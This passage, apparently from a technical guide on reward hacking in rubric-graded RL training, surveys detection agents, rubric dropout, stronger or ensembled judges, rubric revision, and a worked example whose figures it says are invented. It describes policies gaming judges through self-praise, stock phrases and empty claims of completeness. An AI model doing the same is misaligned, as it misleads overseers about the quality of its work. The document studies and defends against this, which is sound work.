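Neither measure describes what the policy has learned to do. Finding that out requires comparing responses from different stages of training. Wang and colleagues, who planted known biases in a judge, built an AI agent to do this. The agent received the training log, with the step, prompt, response, score and rubric for each entry. It was judge-blind, meaning it couldn't see the separate bonus for the planted bias or the score without that bonus. It could sample responses, count phrases, run its own Python analyses, record hypotheses and choose not to raise an alarm.

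The agent flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the bias, at a cost of about $0.05 per run. The researchers tried it with two underlying models, which gave 12 estimates of when exploitation began. Seven fell inside the reference interval, four came 1 to 15 steps before it, and one came 4 steps after it. A simpler monitor that read the policy's reasoning at 16 fixed steps, but not the scores, missed three of the six runs.

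The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the agent. Two of the eight training runs showed no exploitation, but the researchers don't report testing the agent on them. An agent that flagged every log would also have flagged all six runs with exploitation. Before relying on such an agent, a builder should run it on several logs from runs believed to be clean.

The agent also read complete logs after training had ended. During a run it would have only a partial log, and exploitation that has just begun is harder to spot. Its explanations were often imprecise. It attributed a bias toward blessing phrases to "meta-commentary" in one case and to longer responses in another. The planted features were easy to see in the text, and an agent may do much worse at spotting subtle reasoning errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of coding agents in which a detector that compared ten runs at a time scored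 at most 0.4 out of 1 on exploits that depended on meaning.

People can follow the same procedure as the successful agents, which compare high-scoring responses from early and late in training, name a suspicious feature, and count how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints. They then look more closely at the stretch where the feature becomes common. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints is a mistake. One version of the agent did so and dated a bias to step 631, when it had begun around step 116.

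Reading a few responses can give early warning of exploitation. The researchers rated high-scoring responses without knowing which step they came from. In both runs with a bias toward self-praise, they found self-praise in at least 90% of the samples from 10 to 30 steps before the reference interval. However, they knew what to look for, which a builder usually won't.

### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every step. If "well organized" appears in thousands of rubrics, a policy that opens every answer with a tidy list earns credit on all of them. Yang and colleagues try to weaken such shortcuts by leaving out some of the criteria at random:

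1. The builder chooses the share of criteria to drop, f.
2. At each training step, a program drops that share of each prompt's criteria at random but keeps at least three.
3. All 16 responses to the prompt receive scores on the same remaining criteria.
4. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of those that remain.
5. The program draws a new selection at the next step. All evaluations use the full rubric.

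The third step is essential because GRPO compares responses with one another, and without it a response would score higher or lower because its selected criteria were easier or harder. The judge still marks every criterion in one request, so dropout needs no extra judging.

Dropout treats good and exploitable criteria alike. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout shrinks every response's average lead by the same factor, 1 − f, where f is the fraction of criteria dropped. However, the lead is noisier when it comes from fewer criteria. Suppose two responses each lead by 1 point, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The model should therefore learn broad improvements more steadily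 than tricks that satisfy one criterion. The researchers offer this as motivation, not as a proven mechanism.

The table gives gold scores on the test prompts. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
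| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In the 8B science runs, the gold score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The in-domain reward was about the same with and without dropout, so slower training alone doesn't explain the smaller drop.

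The medical gains are less certain than the science gains. Nearly every setting had only one run, but the researchers trained the 4B medical policy twice with 50% dropout. One run had a late score of 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 3-point difference between these two runs is as large as any medical gain in the table. The best value of f is also uncertain. With the 8B medical policy, every value from 20% to 50% scored slightly above no dropout, and 60% scored slightly below.

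A shortcut can survive dropout if several criteria reward it. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped (f = 50%), independent dropout removes both of two near-duplicates only 25% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group together, so it removes both 50% of the time. It had higher gold scores than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain, for the 4B medical policy, is measured against the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. Both block dropout runs scored lower than the stronger one.

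The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria. Dropout could remove only one criterion from the four-criterion ibuprofen rubric because at least three had to remain. It is also clearly dangerous to drop a criterion about harmful advice half the time. The researchers suggest exempting criteria that must always count, but they didn't test this.

### Dropout compared with other remedies

The table strongly supports early stopping, since in every row the peak score without dropout is higher than any late score with dropout. A builder who can identify the peak should stop there, whether or not the run uses dropout. Dropout is more useful as protection against stopping too late, especially since it adds almost no overhead.

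A stronger training judge can raise the peak, which early stopping can't do. In the HealthBench results described earlier, the policy trained with the strong judge peaked higher and kept nearly all of its gain. Dropout left the peaks about the same in most settings. If the budget allows, a better judge is the best of these remedies for undeserved credit, although it doesn't fix a faulty rubric.

Using a stronger judge for only some steps is less effective than it sounds. In arithmetic experiments, Gupta and Joshi occasionally replaced a faulty checker with a correct one. Doing so every tenth step meant that learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing a collapse required the correct checker every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. If the stronger judge cost 20 times as much, judging would cost 2.9 times as much with the first schedule and 10.5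 times as much with the second.

A builder can also train the judge to resist a known exploit. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a judge on short strings of text that had fooled it. Its wrong acceptances during policy training fell from 655 to 42 on average, and none of the eight earlier collapses happened again. A new search still found strings that fooled the improved judge 9% to 31% of the time.

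Several judges help only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine frontier models carried about as much information as two independent judges, according to Gupta and Joshi. Under the usual formula for equally correlated votes,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

this corresponds to a correlation, ρ, of about 0.44. A hundred such judges would count as only 2.3. Better ways of combining the nine votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which tries to correct for shared biases, did better than majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither paper tested its method as a training reward. In the *EvoLM* experiments described earlier, combining five small judges produced slightly worse policies than using one, though those experiments compared overall quality and not resistance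 to exploitation.

The choice of judges matters more than their number. Suppose two judges each wrongly credit 20% of unmet criteria, and the reward requires both to agree. False credit falls to 4% if their errors are independent, but stays at 20% if their errors are identical. The builder can measure how much the errors overlap by comparing both judges' verdicts with human ones on responses from the current policy. A program that checks a fact or a format is often a better second judge than another language model.

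### Changing the rubric during the run

When the rubric is at fault, the builder has to change it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) revises rubrics during training by comparing pairs of responses. Mahmoud and colleagues cite its argument that a rubric written in advance can miss behaviour that only emerges later, and suggest online updates as a next step for their own set-up. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler approach, adding a fixed set of criteria against known tricks, such as responses that evaluate themselves at length.

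Adding a criterion can make a big difference, as the requirement about scope and relevance did in the medical experiments on appropriateness. But updating the criteria can fail if the comparisons include only recent responses, because comparing responses that all share a fault won't reveal it. Some comparisons should therefore use responses from an older checkpoint.

Each change to the rubric also makes the reward curve harder to read, because a drop may just mean that the new rubric is stricter. The builder should keep one version of the rubric fixed for evaluation and refit any learned weights after each change. Scoring saved responses with a new criterion before using it in training will show whether it separates good responses from exploitative ones. *MetaRM* needed similar updates as its judge's critiques changed.

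### A worked decision

The following figures are invented. A company is training a chatbot to answer questions about medicines, and a second judge marks its answers to 300 test prompts. All columns except the last are percentages.

| Step | In-domain reward | Training judge, test prompts | Second judge, test prompts | Overclaim fraction | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71 | 52 | 38 | 17 | −0.31 |
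| 200 | 84 | 61 | 44 | 20 | −0.22 |
| 240 | 88 | 65 | 42 | 25 | −0.23 |
| 280 | 91 | 69 | 40 | 30 | −0.25 |

At step 240, the second judge's score is 2 points below its peak. If the change per prompt has a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 25/√300, or 1.4 points, so the drop could be chance. The builder keeps training but has someone start reading responses. By step 280, the drop is 4 points, almost three standard errors, while the training judge's score has risen by 8 points. Δ has also started to fall. The builder pauses the run and keeps the checkpoint from step 200.

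The inspection starts with the credits the second judge rejects. Most of the new ones concern a single criterion, "explains which blood pressure tablets ibuprofen affects". Many responses now say "This covers every interaction you need to know about" without naming any tablets. The sentence appears in 6% of responses at step 200, 31% at 240 and 58% at 280. To check that the second judge isn't at fault, people compare 50 pairs of responses, each with one from step 200 and one from step 280, without seeing the rubric or knowing which step each response came from. They prefer the earlier response in 34 pairs.

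The builder rewrites the criterion to require the name of at least one affected type of tablet, and instructs the training judge to give no credit for claims of completeness. On the saved responses from step 280, the revised judge removes nearly all the undeserved credit and keeps nearly all the deserved credit. Training resumes from step 200 because the policy at step 280 has already learned to claim completeness. The rubrics are long and repetitive, so the builder also turns on block dropout, but exempts the criteria about dangerous advice.

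If people had preferred the responses from step 280, the builder would have investigated the second judge instead. If both judges' scores had kept rising while people preferred the older responses, the rubric would probably have been at fault, and a stronger training judge would not have fixed it.

The second judge's score isn't part of the reward, so it remains a separate check. But it is no longer fully independent, because the builder has used it to choose a checkpoint and rewrite a criterion. The final comparison should use new prompts and people, or a judge that wasn't used to make these decisions.
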